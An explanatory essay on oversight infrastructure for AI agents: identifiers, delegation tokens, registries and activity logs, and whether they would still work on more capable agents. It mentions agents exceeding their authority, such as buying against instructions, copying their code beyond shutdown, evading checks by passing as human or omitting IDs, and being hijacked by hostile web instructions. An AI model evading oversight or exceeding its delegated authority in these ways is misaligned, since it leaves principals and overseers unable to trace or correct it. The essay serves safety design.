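# Whether oversight infrastructure built for today's AI agents will work for more capable ones

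## What is agent oversight infrastructure, and what does it mean for it to transfer?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as browsing, buying, calling or writing code, with little step-by-step direction. Agent oversight infrastructure is the set of systems outside the agent that let other people find out which agent did something, on whose authority it acted and who must answer for it. Its main parts are identifiers for agents, verifiable statements of their delegated authority, and records of their activity. Companies and standards bodies are building these systems now, mostly to counter fraud, impersonation, hijacked assistants and runaway bots. Some researchers expect the same systems to reduce the risks from far more capable agents later, but others doubt it.

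### A hotel in the wrong Naples

Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's blog post, describes an ordinary failure by an AI agent. A traveller asks it for a quiet oceanfront hotel in Naples for the weekend, and it books a nonrefundable one in Naples, Florida, although the flight goes to Rome. One company may have developed the agent and another may operate it, with several booking platforms and a separate payment company also involved, so each can blame another for the mistake.

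The traveller is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whom others can hold to account for it. The *provider* runs the model behind the agent and keeps the account and its logs. The *operator* is whoever set the agent up and put it to work, which could be a travel company or the traveller herself. The hotel and the booking site are *counterparties*, meaning anyone an agent deals with, including other agents. The *agent instance* that made the booking is one running copy of the agent, with its own user, history, memory and tools. Distinguishing between instances matters because, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, instances of the same agent can have different users and behave differently, and so may deserve different treatment.

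Disputes over an agent's actions are difficult to resolve, usually because the evidence is split across separate records. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

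An *agent identifier* is a unique string for an agent instance, to which people can attach information about it. In the Naples case, it would let the hotel, the platform and the provider match their records and confirm that the instance that held the conversation also made the booking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical instances, which the name of a model or product would not do. An identifier would help this traveller only a little, because she already knows whose concierge she used. It would be more useful to the hotel, which knows less, and to a bank that receives a payment order from an unfamiliar agent and may know nothing about it.

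*Authenticated delegation* is a verifiable statement that a named principal has granted a specific agent specific, limited authority. It commonly takes the form of a *token*, a signed digital credential that an agent presents to show who it is or what it may do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes establishing who acts for whom from limiting how much authority passes to the agent. A delegation for the weekend trip might allow one refundable room in Naples, Italy, for two nights, and the booking site could check the Florida reservation against it before charging the card. Current arrangements are often looser. Luitel explains that a permission a user approved weeks ago may still let an agent complete a purchase today, even when today's instruction was only to search.

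A delegation can hold an agent to a limit, but it cannot correct a badly written one. If the software translates the user's request into a limit of "Naples" rather than "Naples, Italy", the hotel in Florida passes every check. Luitel proposes showing the user the translated rule for approval before the agent begins, and Morgan Lewis similarly suggests that the agent ask for confirmation of the destination, dates and price before a nonrefundable purchase.

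The last piece is the *activity record*, a log of what an agent did, when, with which tools and under whose authority. A good record would show whether the traveller mentioned Italy, whether the agent had information about the flight to Rome, and what the confirmation screen displayed. Identifiers, delegations and records together allow *attribution*, which means tracing an action to the agent instance, account or principal responsible, but they do not determine who pays for the hotel.

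### Training the agent and building around it

Much safety research tries to change the agent itself, for instance by training it to follow its user's instructions or to resist manipulation. Chan and colleagues distinguish this from agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that influence how it interacts with the world. They compare the first approach to training drivers and the second to adding traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras to roads, and they regard the two as complementary. Their list of infrastructure goes beyond oversight to include ways for agents to communicate, make binding commitments to each other and have their mistakes undone.

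The comparison is worth pushing a little further than they take it, because pieces of road infrastructure depend in very different degrees on the goodwill of drivers. A roundabout slows nearly every car by its shape. A traffic light works because most drivers stop at it. A speed camera works even on a driver who would rather escape, but only if the road has a camera, the number plate is genuine and leads to the owner, and an office somewhere sends out the fine. Identifiers and activity records resemble the camera. The same dependencies, put in general terms, give three conditions for judging any mechanism of agent oversight:

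- **Coverage**: the agent's actions pass through the mechanism.
- **Binding**: nobody can forge, lend or shed the credential.
- **Response**: someone able to act does so in time.

A mechanism needs all of them. In the Naples case, coverage fails if the traveller has given the agent her own password, because the booking site then treats the agent as a human customer. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people routinely give agents their personal and workplace credentials, and that companies dealing with consumers' agents may struggle to tell them from humans. Binding fails if another program can obtain the agent's token and use it. Response fails if nobody notices the error until the traveller is in Rome, even if everything else is in order.

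Computer scientists were already considering protocols for networks of software agents in the 1980s, as Chan and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Research on how to govern agents built on today's general-purpose models is more recent. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), working within research on fairness and accountability, argued that researchers should anticipate the harms of such systems before wide deployment. They treated agency as a matter of degree. They considered a system more agentic if its designers specify less about how to reach a goal, if it acts more directly without a person in between, if it behaves more as though it had a measurable objective, and if it plans further ahead. They insisted that a system's agency does not shift responsibility away from humans.

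In the same year, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed a list of practices to address the concern. In its running example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer, the company deploying the assistant, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. The proposed remedies included a unique identifier for every agent instance, which a counterparty could demand before a high-stakes transaction, and a ledger of the agent's actions for the user. The paper also warned that people might one day lose the ability to shut some agents down, perhaps because an agent had copied its own code to machines beyond their reach. From early on, then, researchers proposed some of the same tools for both unwanted purchases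 and loss of control. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by a group again led by Chan, then developed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as a package.

### The transfer claim

The claim that today's infrastructure will help with tomorrow's agents is seldom laid out as an argument. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Identifiers, authenticated delegation and activity records serve present needs, so companies and governments will adopt them without waiting for more dangerous agents.
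2. Adoption takes years.
3. Later and more capable agents will act through the same channels, such as banks, websites, phone networks and cloud accounts.
4. Therefore, building the infrastructure early buys safety later.

There is decent evidence that adoption of oversight infrastructure for today's agents has begun. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a Google Cloud product that gives each agent its own identity and ties it to a trusted computing environment, so that another agent cannot reuse a stolen credential. It cites this and similar work as a sign that agent identity, which each application previously had to manage itself, is becoming shared cloud infrastructure.

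Adoption is likely to be slow because many of these systems are worth little until others recognise them. Chan and colleagues make this point about identifiers and agent-to-agent communication protocols. They also note that a tool that lets a user review or undo an agent's actions is useful at once, even if few others adopt it, and that tools for capabilities that are still far off can wait. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for identifiers and other systems that need many users, and weak for some of the rest.

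Whether later agents will use the same channels is less certain. Chan and colleagues suggest that online services could give agents a separate entrance, where it would be easier to require an identifier. In 2025 they expected agents to prefer such entrances because agents had trouble with websites made for people. They added that this trouble might soon pass, so encouraging the separate entrance could be urgent. This also gives a reason to doubt that the infrastructure will transfer, since an agent that can easily use websites made for people has less reason to use an entrance where it is checked.

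Even if all the premises are true, they establish only that the infrastructure will be in place and that later agents will encounter it, not that it will work on them. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that whatever identifies or limits a weak agent when it tries to access a bank will also identify or limit a strong one. Much of the dispute about transfer is about this premise.

Chan and colleagues make a mild version of this claim. They write that progress on agent infrastructure "can prepare society for the adoption of more advanced agents", but they take no position on what to build first and say that infrastructure is not a complete solution. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), a Johns Hopkins professor and two members of the Center for AI Safety (a research and advocacy organisation), go further in an essay. They call the present a critical period and argue that choices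 made now will shape how increasingly capable agents affect the world. They want registries that tie agents to a responsible legal person, and they cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 as a case where tracing succeeded but might not next time.

Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. A malicious operator could cover its tracks, an agent with no human principal might run on poorly monitored machines, and an agent shut out of the banking system could turn to cryptocurrency. To address the last gap, they suggest training agents to refuse unregulated currencies unless a human authorises their use, which means going back to changing the agent where the infrastructure fails. Hadfield is also a senior author of the 2025 paper, so the two works do not support the claim independently. Both are proposals, and neither reports testing any mechanism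 against an agent that was trying to get round it.

The case for NIST's work on agent identity does not depend on the transfer claim. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a NIST concept paper, proposes applying existing identity standards to agents that do jobs inside organisations, such as managing calendars, analysing security data and deploying software. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a later NIST post, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The post argues from familiar security problems, including shared passwords, keys that stay valid for too long and overly broad permissions. A company has reason to fix these even if agents never improve again, so someone who rejects the transfer claim can still favour building the infrastructure. The claim affects how much anyone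 should rely on that infrastructure when planning for more capable agents, and which designs are worth extra money now.

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues limits the initial effort to settings where an organisation controls both the agents and the systems they touch, which is where coverage is easiest to achieve. It leaves out agents that arrive from untrusted outside sources, which are harder to cover and are the agents for which the transfer claim matters most.

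### What could carry over, and to which agents

Oversight infrastructure includes three things that could fare quite differently as agents become more capable. The first is the technical design, such as the format of an identifier, the rules for signing a token, and the fields in a log. The second is the habit of using it and the institutions that grow around that habit, such as a registry that answers queries, or a bank fraud desk that asks for an agent's identifier and knows whom to call at the provider. The third is legal powers, for example to make a provider disclose the customer behind an identifier or to have an account frozen. If attackers broke a token format in a few years, the bank could replace the format and keep its fraud desk. But even a flawless token does little for a victim if nobody has a duty to respond to their complaint.

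Design is well ahead of law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reviews several academic proposals, including one by Chan and colleagues, and notes that each binds an agent to a user or deployer at the technical layer. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents and no technical standard that covered a delegation from beginning to end. In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act. According to Luitel's summary, it would generally require agents with documented and revocable authority to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegation, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved in a transaction.

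"More capable agents" can also mean several things. Agents may become more skilled, and so better at finding flaws in a check or passing for a person. They may become more numerous. Even if no single agent improves, larger numbers make it easier to mount a *Sybil attack*, in which one party creates many identities to pose as many parties, and they produce more activity records than people can read. Or agents may become less willing to cooperate with oversight. These changes need not happen together. A highly skilled agent may present its credentials whenever asked and keep excellent records, while a fraudster may run ten thousand mediocre agents that identify themselves only when they cannot avoid it.

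An agent may evade oversight because its operator wants it to, or because the agent has come to pursue something that neither its operator nor its principal asked for. Banks and platforms have decades of experience with dishonest customers, and some of that experience will probably carry over to dishonest operators. There is much less experience with software that evades controls on its own initiative.

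Critics raise three objections to the claim that the infrastructure will transfer. The first is that it won't cover *open-weight agents*, whose models anyone can download and run, especially *self-hosted* ones, which have no provider. The second is that skilled enough agents will get past the checks by stealing credentials, passing as human or talking someone into letting them through. The third is that standards written early will suit only weak agents and then persist through *lock-in*, where an inferior standard survives because too much depends on it to switch.

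## How would an identifier for an AI agent work when agents can be copied?

Most identity systems rely on something that is hard to duplicate. A passport refers to one body, and an aircraft's tail number to one airframe. AI agents have nothing comparable, because a user can copy a conversation halfway through and continue it in two directions, software can combine two agents into one, and a provider can run thousands of instances of the same agent at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed attempt to give identifiers to all of these agents and instances. It predates *Infrastructure for AI Agents* and has the same lead author.

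### An identifier and the information attached to it

Chan and colleagues define an ID as a container that holds an identifier and a set of attributes. They suggest an identifier with two parts separated by a colon, one shared by every instance of the system and one unique to the instance. The agent that booked the hotel in Naples might carry something like "concierge-4:83c1". An attribute is any information that could help someone decide whether and how to deal with the instance. Attributes could include past incidents, test results, safety certificates, the operator's standing instructions to the model, or a list of other instances that this one started.

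Some attributes concern a single instance, while others apply to every instance of a system or every agent of one user. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest a system card (the developer's published description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. The card and the database would be the same for every customer, so whether it is worth identifying individual instances depends mainly on how useful the ancestor and descendant IDs are.

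Services, users and other agents would receive an ID while dealing with the agent. Auditors and regulators would usually get it later, from someone else's records. These parties should not all see the same information. A bank might need to know whether an agent's instructions contain a jailbreak (text designed to defeat the model's safety training), but it should not see the user's private details in those instructions. Chan and colleagues think the user's legal identity, if an ID includes it at all, may be appropriate only for government authorities. They also concede that it is hard to stop anyone who has received a name from passing it on.

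### Three ways to fake an ID

A hotel that receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the claimed author really issued it, and that it belongs to the agent now asking for a room. It also has to trust the author, a condition that Chan and colleagues set aside as a social question. Each of the technical conditions corresponds to an attack:

- **Tampering**: an attacker changes the ID in transit, for example by deleting an incident. Ordinary encryption of web traffic prevents this.
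- **ID spoofing**: an attacker writes a new ID and claims that a reputable provider issued it. A digital signature prevents this, because only the provider holds the key that produces it and anyone can check the result.
- **Instance spoofing**: an attacker takes a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent. The signature is no help here, since the provider really did sign the ID.

Preventing instance spoofing requires tying the ID to what the agent is currently sending. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that attaches signed claims about origin to images and other content. In more recent designs, the agent's software proves its identity by signing its requests with a secret key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires such proof in addition to an identifier. It also forbids giving the language model access to the keys,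 so that a malicious web page cannot get the model to reveal them.

Anyone who copies a running agent together with its key has two programs that can both prove they are the same instance. *AI Identity* therefore concludes that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware, for example by keeping the key in a chip that will not release it. Kasselman and colleagues describe such hardware as a way to raise assurance, but do not require it. The rules below deal fairly well with copied histories, which are mostly a bookkeeping problem, but no naming rule can fix a copied key, because the key is no longer tied to a single instance.

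### Why existing labels do not do the job

A service may already see an agent's *API key* (a secret string that a program sends to gain access), user account and internet (IP) address. Chan and colleagues argue that none of these identifies an individual instance. An API key usually identifies a user or device, and only to one service. An account identifies the user but doesn't distinguish between that user's agents. An IP address identifies a machine or network, which for a hosted agent may be a provider's data centre serving many customers. An agent could also send its name as plain text, but any attacker could send the same text.

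The difference shows when an agent malfunctions. In one of their scenarios, a user leaves an agent running to collect recommendations, but it starts to spam discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's key and block its address, but the agent can carry on at forums it has not yet visited. If the agent had shown every forum the same ID, the provider would receive several complaints about one instance and, if it read them, could stop that instance and tell the user.

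Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *InterSAGE* that a website's security certificate ties a key to a domain name but doesn't show who built an agent, what code it runs or who deployed it.

According to figures in *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations currently treat agents as having identities of their own, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An organisation whose agents share a key may be unable to tell which of them took an action, let alone explain the action to a bank.

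### Rules for copies, branches and mergers

Most of Chan and colleagues' rules for assigning identifiers follow from treating an instance as one initial user with one history of interaction.

| Event | Identifier | Link |
|---|---|---|
| A user starts a new conversation or task | New | None needed |
| A provider reloads a saved instance | Same as before | To the old ID, if the provider assigns a new one |
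| A user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | One for each branch | To the common ancestor |
| Software combines several instances | New, for the composite | To each constituent |
| A user fine-tunes the system (trains it further on new data) | New system identifier | To the original system |

A reloaded instance keeps its identifier because its earlier incidents and instructions are still relevant to what it will do. Two branches need separate identifiers because, after the split, they affect each other only by communicating or by changing something they share, such as a bank account. A composite agent needs a new identifier because the agents combined to make it can keep running alongside it.

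The links are meant to pass on information about whatever could affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden hostile instructions, and a user then copies the agent. The copy has the same page in its history, so anyone dealing with it would want to know what happened to the original. Chan and colleagues note that with these links, it matters much less where we draw the line between an instance and its copy, since the relevant information is available either way. I find this the most useful idea in the design because we don't have to settle whether a copied agent is "really" the same agent.

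Users can break the links without much skill. If someone pastes an old conversation into a new window, the new instance has no recorded ancestor. If someone runs a program on their own computer that combines the answers of two hosted agents, neither provider can see the composite. A provider could compare its customers' inputs for suspicious similarities, but Chan and colleagues consider that invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high.

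### Forty scam callers

Chan and colleagues also sketch a case of scam calls, and adding some numbers to it shows how much depends on the links. Suppose a fraudster starts an agent with provider A. The agent starts 40 sub-agents, 25 with provider A and 15 with provider B, and they all call people through a phone company that asks for an ID and stores it with the record of each call. If everything works, an investigation could go like this:

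1. A victim of one of provider B's sub-agents complains. The phone company finds the call and the sub-agent's ID, which shows that provider B runs the system.
2. The police take the ID to provider B, with a warrant if they need one. The ID links to an ancestor at provider A.
3. Provider A finds the first agent, the account behind it, and links to all 40 descendants.
4. The providers stop the agents, and the phone company searches its records for the other 39 IDs, which may turn up victims who never complained.

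The weak point is the link between the providers. Provider A can see when a customer starts another instance on its own platform, but provider B sees only a request from a customer's program. Unless the first agent sends its own ID with that request, and provider B checks and stores it, the 15 sub-agents look like new instances with no parent. A fraudster has good reason to make the agent omit the ID. The complaint then leads to an account at provider B, perhaps under another name, while the 25 sub-agents at provider A keep calling. Investigators would have to connect the two accounts the usual way, through payment records and addresses.

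The chain can also fail at either end. The agents may have no ID if the fraudster uses a provider that issues none, or runs them at home, and the phone company connects them anyway. Even an unbroken chain leads only to an account, which the fraudster may have opened with someone else's identity documents. Chan and colleagues warn that relying heavily on IDs that attackers can fake would lead to innocent users being accused, and that these users may not know how to show that the system is at fault. They advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

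The paper predicts only that IDs would save time in this case, because the police could trace the callers' IP addresses through internet companies without them. The case is hypothetical, so the amount of time saved is a guess.

### A registry of agents and their principals

A newer design ties each agent to a legally responsible principal. Hadfield and colleagues report that it was proposed at a workshop in August 2026, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry worked on infrastructure for agents. An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would record its principal and give it a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. The identifier would show that somebody is responsible for the agent without revealing who. A counterparty with a grievance could ask the registry to trace the identifier to the principal.

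The registry would also hold an *agent profile*. Its standard contents would include the models the agent uses and the tests they have undergone, the provider, the principal, and what the agent may do and who approved it. Counterparties would choose how much to check. A newspaper seller could ignore identity, another counterparty could confirm only that an identifier exists, and a bank handling a large transfer could ask for the principal's name. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release it only after an agent had caused harm, through due process of law. The participants think industry could start on this with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation.

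Designers still need to settle whether every counterparty sees the same identifier for an agent. In online login systems, "pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different pseudonym, so that two shops cannot discover that they share a customer. But Hadfield and colleagues compare their identifier to a licence plate, which looks the same to everyone. If the forums in the spam example each saw a different string, only the registry could notice that one agent was spamming them all. With a shared string, the forums could discover this by comparing records, but advertisers could compare records too.

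For the scam calls, an advantage of the registry over the 2024 design is that it could connect the sub-agents at both providers through their common principal, even without a link between parent and child. But this works only if the fraudster registers them all under one identity, and a registry that checks identity documents carelessly would let him use several.

The newer proposal is less complete on copying. Hadfield and colleagues say that a protocol should track the ancestry of agents that fork, clone or merge, and should suit agents that exist "for 20 milliseconds or 20 years". They do not explain how, and their list of standard profile contents omits ancestry. If a copy inherits its parent's identifier, all 40 callers share one name and nobody can block one without blocking the rest. If each copy must register, the registry has to keep up with every sub-agent that any agent starts.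 If two people's agents merge, it is also unclear which person is the principal. The 2024 design would give the merged agent a new ID linked to both originals, which preserves the history but doesn't establish who the principal is.

For very short-lived agents, the older design is simpler because the provider assigns the identifier as it starts the instance, whereas a query to a registry on another continent would take longer than 20 milliseconds. A workable system will probably register the long-lived agent and leave identifying its instances to whoever runs them. *The agent URI Scheme and Verifiable Agent Identity* (Narvaneni and Ravi, 2026) proposes roughly this. An agent has a lasting name, such as "agent://example.com/planner", and each running instance gets its own key and a token valid for at most an hour. Long-term keys then stay out of the running agents, so a thief who copies an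 instance gets a credential that soon expires. However, nobody can revoke an individual token before it expires.

### How far the standards have got

Narvaneni and Ravi's proposal is an internet draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. Theirs is an individual submission with no formal standing.

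The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has gone further. The IETF's working group on identity for running software adopted it and, by September 2026, had replaced it with a successor under the group's own name. It mostly explains how to combine existing standards, which may be why it advanced. It is still a draft, though, and it treats agents as a kind of software workload, each with exactly one identifier. Other proposals cover other parts of the system, such as looking up the registration data behind an agent identifier (Yu, 2026).

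The proposals differ on what an identifier refers to. For Chan and colleagues, it is one instance with one history, and for Narvaneni and Ravi, it is an agent that may have many instances. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, derives a permanent identifier from the document that created the agent, and a change of owner produces a new identifier. Zou and colleagues want a credential with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs, so that an attacker who takes over the operator's systems still can't pass off different code as the developer's. Their position paper leaves performance tests for later. Until these differences narrow, a hotel that records one type of identifier may be unable to match it to a provider's records of another.

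### What an ID cannot vouch for

An ID can pass every technical check and still contain inaccurate information. Chan and colleagues distinguish verifiability, which concerns where an ID came from and which agent it belongs to, from the accuracy of its attributes. A provider can link to the wrong document or forget to update the right one. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card since the first release. They suggest regular audits.

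Lying is even easier when nobody checks the claim. Under Narvaneni and Ravi's draft, a counterparty can verify that a request comes from a holder of the agent's key, but the agent's publisher can enter any name for the operator. In their example, the owner of "attacker.example" claims to be "Example Travel Ltd" and links to the real company's website. The draft forbids software from displaying an operator's name as verified unless someone has confirmed it by other means. An agent's stated intent, which Hadfield and colleagues suggest as an optional field in the profile, is much harder to check than a company's name.

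Certificates attached to an ID could fill the gap. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, an auditor examines an agent's history for hostile instructions and, finding none, adds a certificate that other people's agents can read. But lax checking can make a certificate worse than useless. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify the sites it certified, so a seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had more to gain from one than sites that people already trusted. A stricter competitor, BBBOnline, did somewhat better. An agent registry that charges a small fee and does little checking would likely attract untrustworthy agents for the same reasons.

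Even a certificate issued honestly and carefully describes the agent only as it was when checked. An agent certified free of hostile instructions may read some minutes later. *AI Identity* notes that a credential can establish what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input.

### Privacy and surveillance

The attributes most useful to an investigator often reveal the most about the user. The auditor in the certification scenario has to read the agent's entire history, which for a personal assistant could include its owner's illnesses, travel and debts. An identifier without attributes can also reveal information about the user. Chan and colleagues compare it to the cookies that track people across websites. Services that record the same identifier can piece together what a long-running agent has been doing, and for whom.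 Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence that agent. A provider's database connecting identifiers to accounts would be valuable to thieves, and an overreaching government could demand it.

Under Hood's draft, every request would carry an owner identifier that leads to a record of the principal's legal identity. That would make attribution easy, but it would be hard for people to send an agent to read about a disease or a political party without the request being traceable to them.

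Most replies rely on revealing less. Narvaneni and Ravi tell operators not to put user details in agent names and advise against giving each user a separately named agent. Many users would instead share one agent identity, with random, short-lived identifiers for the instances. Pairwise pseudonyms would make it harder for services to pool their records, and escrow would require a legal procedure to link an identifier to a name. These measures work reasonably well against snooping by companies, but less well against a state whose courts do not restrain it, because the state could easily go to the registry or the escrow agent for the information. Limiting mandatory IDs to business agents, or to a few consequential activities, would reduce the exposure, though scammers would then claim to be private individuals to avoid the requirement.

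Chan and colleagues expect that if services come to prefer agents with IDs, agents without them will be at a severe disadvantage, and their users may have little choice but to accept the surveillance. They recommend limited experiments in areas such as financial transactions and contacting people, where unidentified agents get slower service instead of being excluded. Hadfield and colleagues mention that people who use no agent may also be burdened by having to keep proving they are human. The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* for a group on authenticating bots warns against creating new "choke points" around the identity of software other than browsers.

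### What carries over to more capable agents

Very little in the naming scheme depends on agents having limited abilities. However capable an agent is, a unique string remains unique and a signature check tests whether the sender holds a key. The rules for branches and composites would also still apply. But more capable agents may well start more sub-agents, work with more providers and run for longer, which would make records of ancestry more valuable and harder to keep. An agent that runs for years may also change so much that one identifier for its whole run is too coarse. For such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that an identifier could refer to an instance during a particular period.

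An agent that has an ID may not present it. The phone company in the scam case had an ID to store only because it asked for one before connecting the calls. An agent that can pass as a human customer, or find a phone company that doesn't ask, leaves no ID to trace. Even when an agent does present its ID, a different agent may be the one that benefits. An agent with a good ID can make a purchase and hand over the goods, which Chan and colleagues compare to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. They think people will hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation. That risk should deter a business that has used the same ID for years, but it matters little to a fraudster who can quickly get a new one.

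## Do limits on delegated authority hold for a more capable agent?

An airline can use an identifier to check which agent is asking for a ticket, but not whether the agent's user wants it to buy one. Authenticated delegation is meant to let the airline check that too. If the limits on the agent's authority sit outside its model and the airline enforces them, they should hold for a more capable agent as well as for a weak one. Whether they do depends largely on how the agent gets its authority, and many agents today get it in a way that hardly limits them.

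### Borrowing the user's login

The quickest way to let an agent act for a user is to give it the user's password or let it work in a browser where the user is already logged in. The agent can then do whatever the user can. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, calls this impersonation. The paper argues for replacing it with delegation, in which an agent proves that it has limited authority and stays distinguishable from its user. It also warns that agents that directly operate a browser or screen bypass the permission checks that services build for programs.

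Many programs use API keys instead, and anyone who obtains a key can use it. NIST's August 2026 post on identity foundations reports that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

When an agent uses a person's login, its instructions are often the only limit on what it can do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) consider a user who puts her credit card details in the prompt and tells the agent to keep to a budget. The budget holds only if the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it. The researchers would prefer that the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit.

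Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, describes a better arrangement in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent working for one person has its own identity, and each of its requests also carries that person's identity. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do. If an engineer is allowed to delete servers but her agent is only allowed to propose changes, the agent cannot delete a server. This rule is harder to apply when an agent serves several people with different permissions, as in a team's chat channel. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation found no popular protocol for such shared agents.

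### How OAuth and OpenID Connect delegate authority

*OAuth 2.0* is the standard behind the familiar screen that asks whether an app may read your calendar. South and colleagues use the example of a calendar service that wants a user's itinerary from an airline. In outline, it works like this:

1. The calendar service sends the user to the airline's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, called *scopes*.
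2. The user logs in with the airline and approves the list. The calendar service never receives her password.
3. The airline issues an *access token* to the calendar service.
4. The calendar service presents the token, and the airline returns the itinerary but refuses anything outside the scopes.

The token keeps working after the user goes offline, which suits agents that work alone for hours. *OpenID Connect* builds on OAuth to let services also identify the user. A company, the OpenID provider, checks the user's login and issues a signed ID token that other services accept.

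South and colleagues extend both standards to agents. The user logs in with her OpenID provider, registers the agent there, and issues it a delegation token. Three tokens then support the agent's request:

| Token | Contents | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who the user is | The OpenID provider signs it |
| Agent-ID token | The agent's identifier, and optionally its documentation, capabilities and limitations | It rests on the agent's registration with the provider |
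| Delegation token | What the agent may do for the user and until when, with references to the other two tokens | The user signs it |

The counterparty verifies the signatures, confirms that the delegation token refers to this user and this agent, and compares the request with the limits. Because the token refers to both, a thief cannot attach one agent's delegation to another agent's ID. The counterparty has to trust the OpenID provider, but it doesn't need to have dealt with the user or her agent before.

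A token provides little security if anyone can register an agent without a check. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, relied on a method that let any program register itself with a server and receive credentials. South's OpenID paper calls this a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

The delegation token should also contain an expiry time or a means of revocation. The counterparty can check an expiry time against a clock. Revocation takes more work because a signed token looks the same after the user has changed her mind, so the counterparty has to ask whether it is still valid. A token that lasts an hour may be fine for searching hotels, but a bank should confirm that the token is still valid before it transfers money.

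Asking the OpenID provider reduces privacy, since the provider can learn where the agent does business. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the user or agent stores and presents directly, disclosing only what the counterparty needs. These would need more work to support revocation on a large scale, so South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two approaches to be most practical.

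### One flight under €500

Suppose Marta wants her agent to buy one flight from Madrid to Rome for less than €500 before Friday. A delegation token for this, invented here and written out in words, could contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| User | Marta Ruiz, by reference to her ID token |
| Agent | Instance "concierge-4:83c1", by reference to its agent-ID token |
| Permitted action | Buy one ticket, Madrid to Rome, for Marta Ruiz |
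| Seller | Airline A |
| Price | Less than €500, including all fees |
| Expiry | Thursday, 23:59, Madrid time |
| Revocation | Check with Marta's OpenID provider |
| Signature | Marta's |

On Wednesday the agent asks for a seat at €462. The airline checks the signatures, the expiry time, the route and the price, asks the provider whether Marta has revoked the token, and sells the ticket. It would refuse a seat at €512, however good the agent's reasons for wanting it, and it would refuse the €462 seat if the agent asked on Friday morning.

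An ordinary OAuth scope, such as "make bookings", is too coarse to limit an agent to one action on one resource. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request permission that specific, as Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* explains.

The hardest limit to enforce is that the agent may buy only one ticket. Airline A can count the tickets it has sold under the token, but if the token were good at three airlines, each could sell Marta a ticket without knowing about the others. The token therefore names a single seller. Alternatively, one party, perhaps the payment company, could keep count for all the airlines.

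Even a single seller has to handle repeated requests. In a workflow that Biometric Update describes, an employee's agent asks for access to a dashboard, and the system accepts the confirmed request only once. If the reply gets lost and the agent repeats the request, the system returns the original tracking number. Without a similar safeguard, a lost reply from the airline could leave Marta with two tickets.

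Someone also has to turn Marta's words into these fields, and "before Friday" could refer to the purchase or to the flight. South and colleagues would have a language model draft the rule and, like Luitel, would have the user check it. In their example, a user allows an agent into directories about "projectAlpha" but not into financial folders, and the model turns this into explicit permissions.

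They recommend starting with limits on resources, such as files, databases and accounts, because ordinary software can enforce those reliably. A task such as "draft a financial report" is much harder to write down as a list of permitted operations. They leave for future work the question of how reliably a model translates the user's words into rules.

### When agents delegate to other agents

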